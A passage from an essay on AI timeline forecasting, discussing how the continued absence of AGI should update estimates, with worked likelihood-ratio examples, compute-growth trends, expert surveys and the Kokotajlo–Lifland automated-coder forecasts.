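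His calendar dates can quickly become outdated if computing power grows faster than he forecast. For the largest training run of 2036, his cautious scenario implied about 2,200 times as much computing as the largest of 2020, and his aggressive one about 2.2 million times as much. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the first increase takes five years and the second takes ten. Anyone who believes computing power drives progress should therefore expect most of the trials he spread over 16 years to happen well before 2036. If those trials fail, the evidence against AGI will also come sooner.

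A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* drew a bolder conclusion from the growth in effort. If the number of people interested in AI's timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling before it, so we probably do too. The arithmetic is right, but people in 1970 or 1990 could have argued the same way and would have been wrong. The argument also assumes that we are a random sample of everyone who will ever ask the question, including people not yet born, which is a disputed assumption about observer selection.

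### What current forecasts do with the past

Most recent forecasts give the long record of failure little or no explicit role. The simplest approach extends a trend. Suppose the best AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and this length doubles every six months. AI could then complete tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, after 20 months. The absence of a more capable system affects this calculation only by setting the starting point, so the date would be the same after seven years of failure as after seventy.

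The AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland combine a trend with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Their first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original model used METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much computing power such a system would need, adjusted for better software.

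In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August they had moved their dates slightly earlier again. The update also mentions researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research even sooner, and many other researchers who expect it later.

A model in which AI speeds up AI research can account for the absence of superintelligence so far in its estimate of how strong that feedback is. If AI already helps with research and progress has barely sped up, the feedback must be weak, and the forecast dates move later. This is a better use of the evidence than counting years, because it draws on how a particular feedback loop behaved when it had a chance to run. Forecasters still disagree about what to conclude from the loop inside AI companies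 so far.

Surveys of experts let each respondent decide how much past failure matters. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Under Davidson's rule, another year without success should have moved the date slightly later, but it moved 13 years earlier, presumably because AI systems had gained new abilities in the meantime. The wording of the question made an even larger difference than the year of the survey, since the 50% date was 2116 when researchers were asked when machines could take over every occupation.

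Two more years without success can be stronger evidence than the past 70 if someone has clearly forecast that success is likely within those two. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 and another gives 10%. If none exists by then, L is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, in favour of the second person. By comparison, the 70 years without AGI since 1956 give an L of only 0.81 when p = 1/300.

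### Human-level AI is a different target

An automated coder is less capable than AGI, which is in turn less capable than a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In their first update of 2026, they moved its expected date about a year and a half earlier. Even that system might only equal the best humans, whereas a superintelligence must be far better than them.

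As long as no AI has reached the human level, everyone expects there to be no AI superintelligence, whether or not they believe in a fast takeoff. A forecaster who has already lowered the chance of AGI because it hasn't arrived therefore shouldn't also lower the chance of a fast takeoff because superintelligence hasn't arrived, since that would count the same failure twice. An early date for AGI also doesn't settle the date of superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 might expect superintelligence a year later or in the 2050s.

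Once human-level AI exists, a continued absence of superintelligence would be much stronger evidence against a fast takeoff. Suppose believers in a fast takeoff give an 80% chance that superintelligence follows within two years, and sceptics give 5%. If those two years pass without one, L is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, and someone who gave the believers' view a 50% chance of being right should lower that to 17%. People who expect a takeoff to last decades would have little reason to change their minds.
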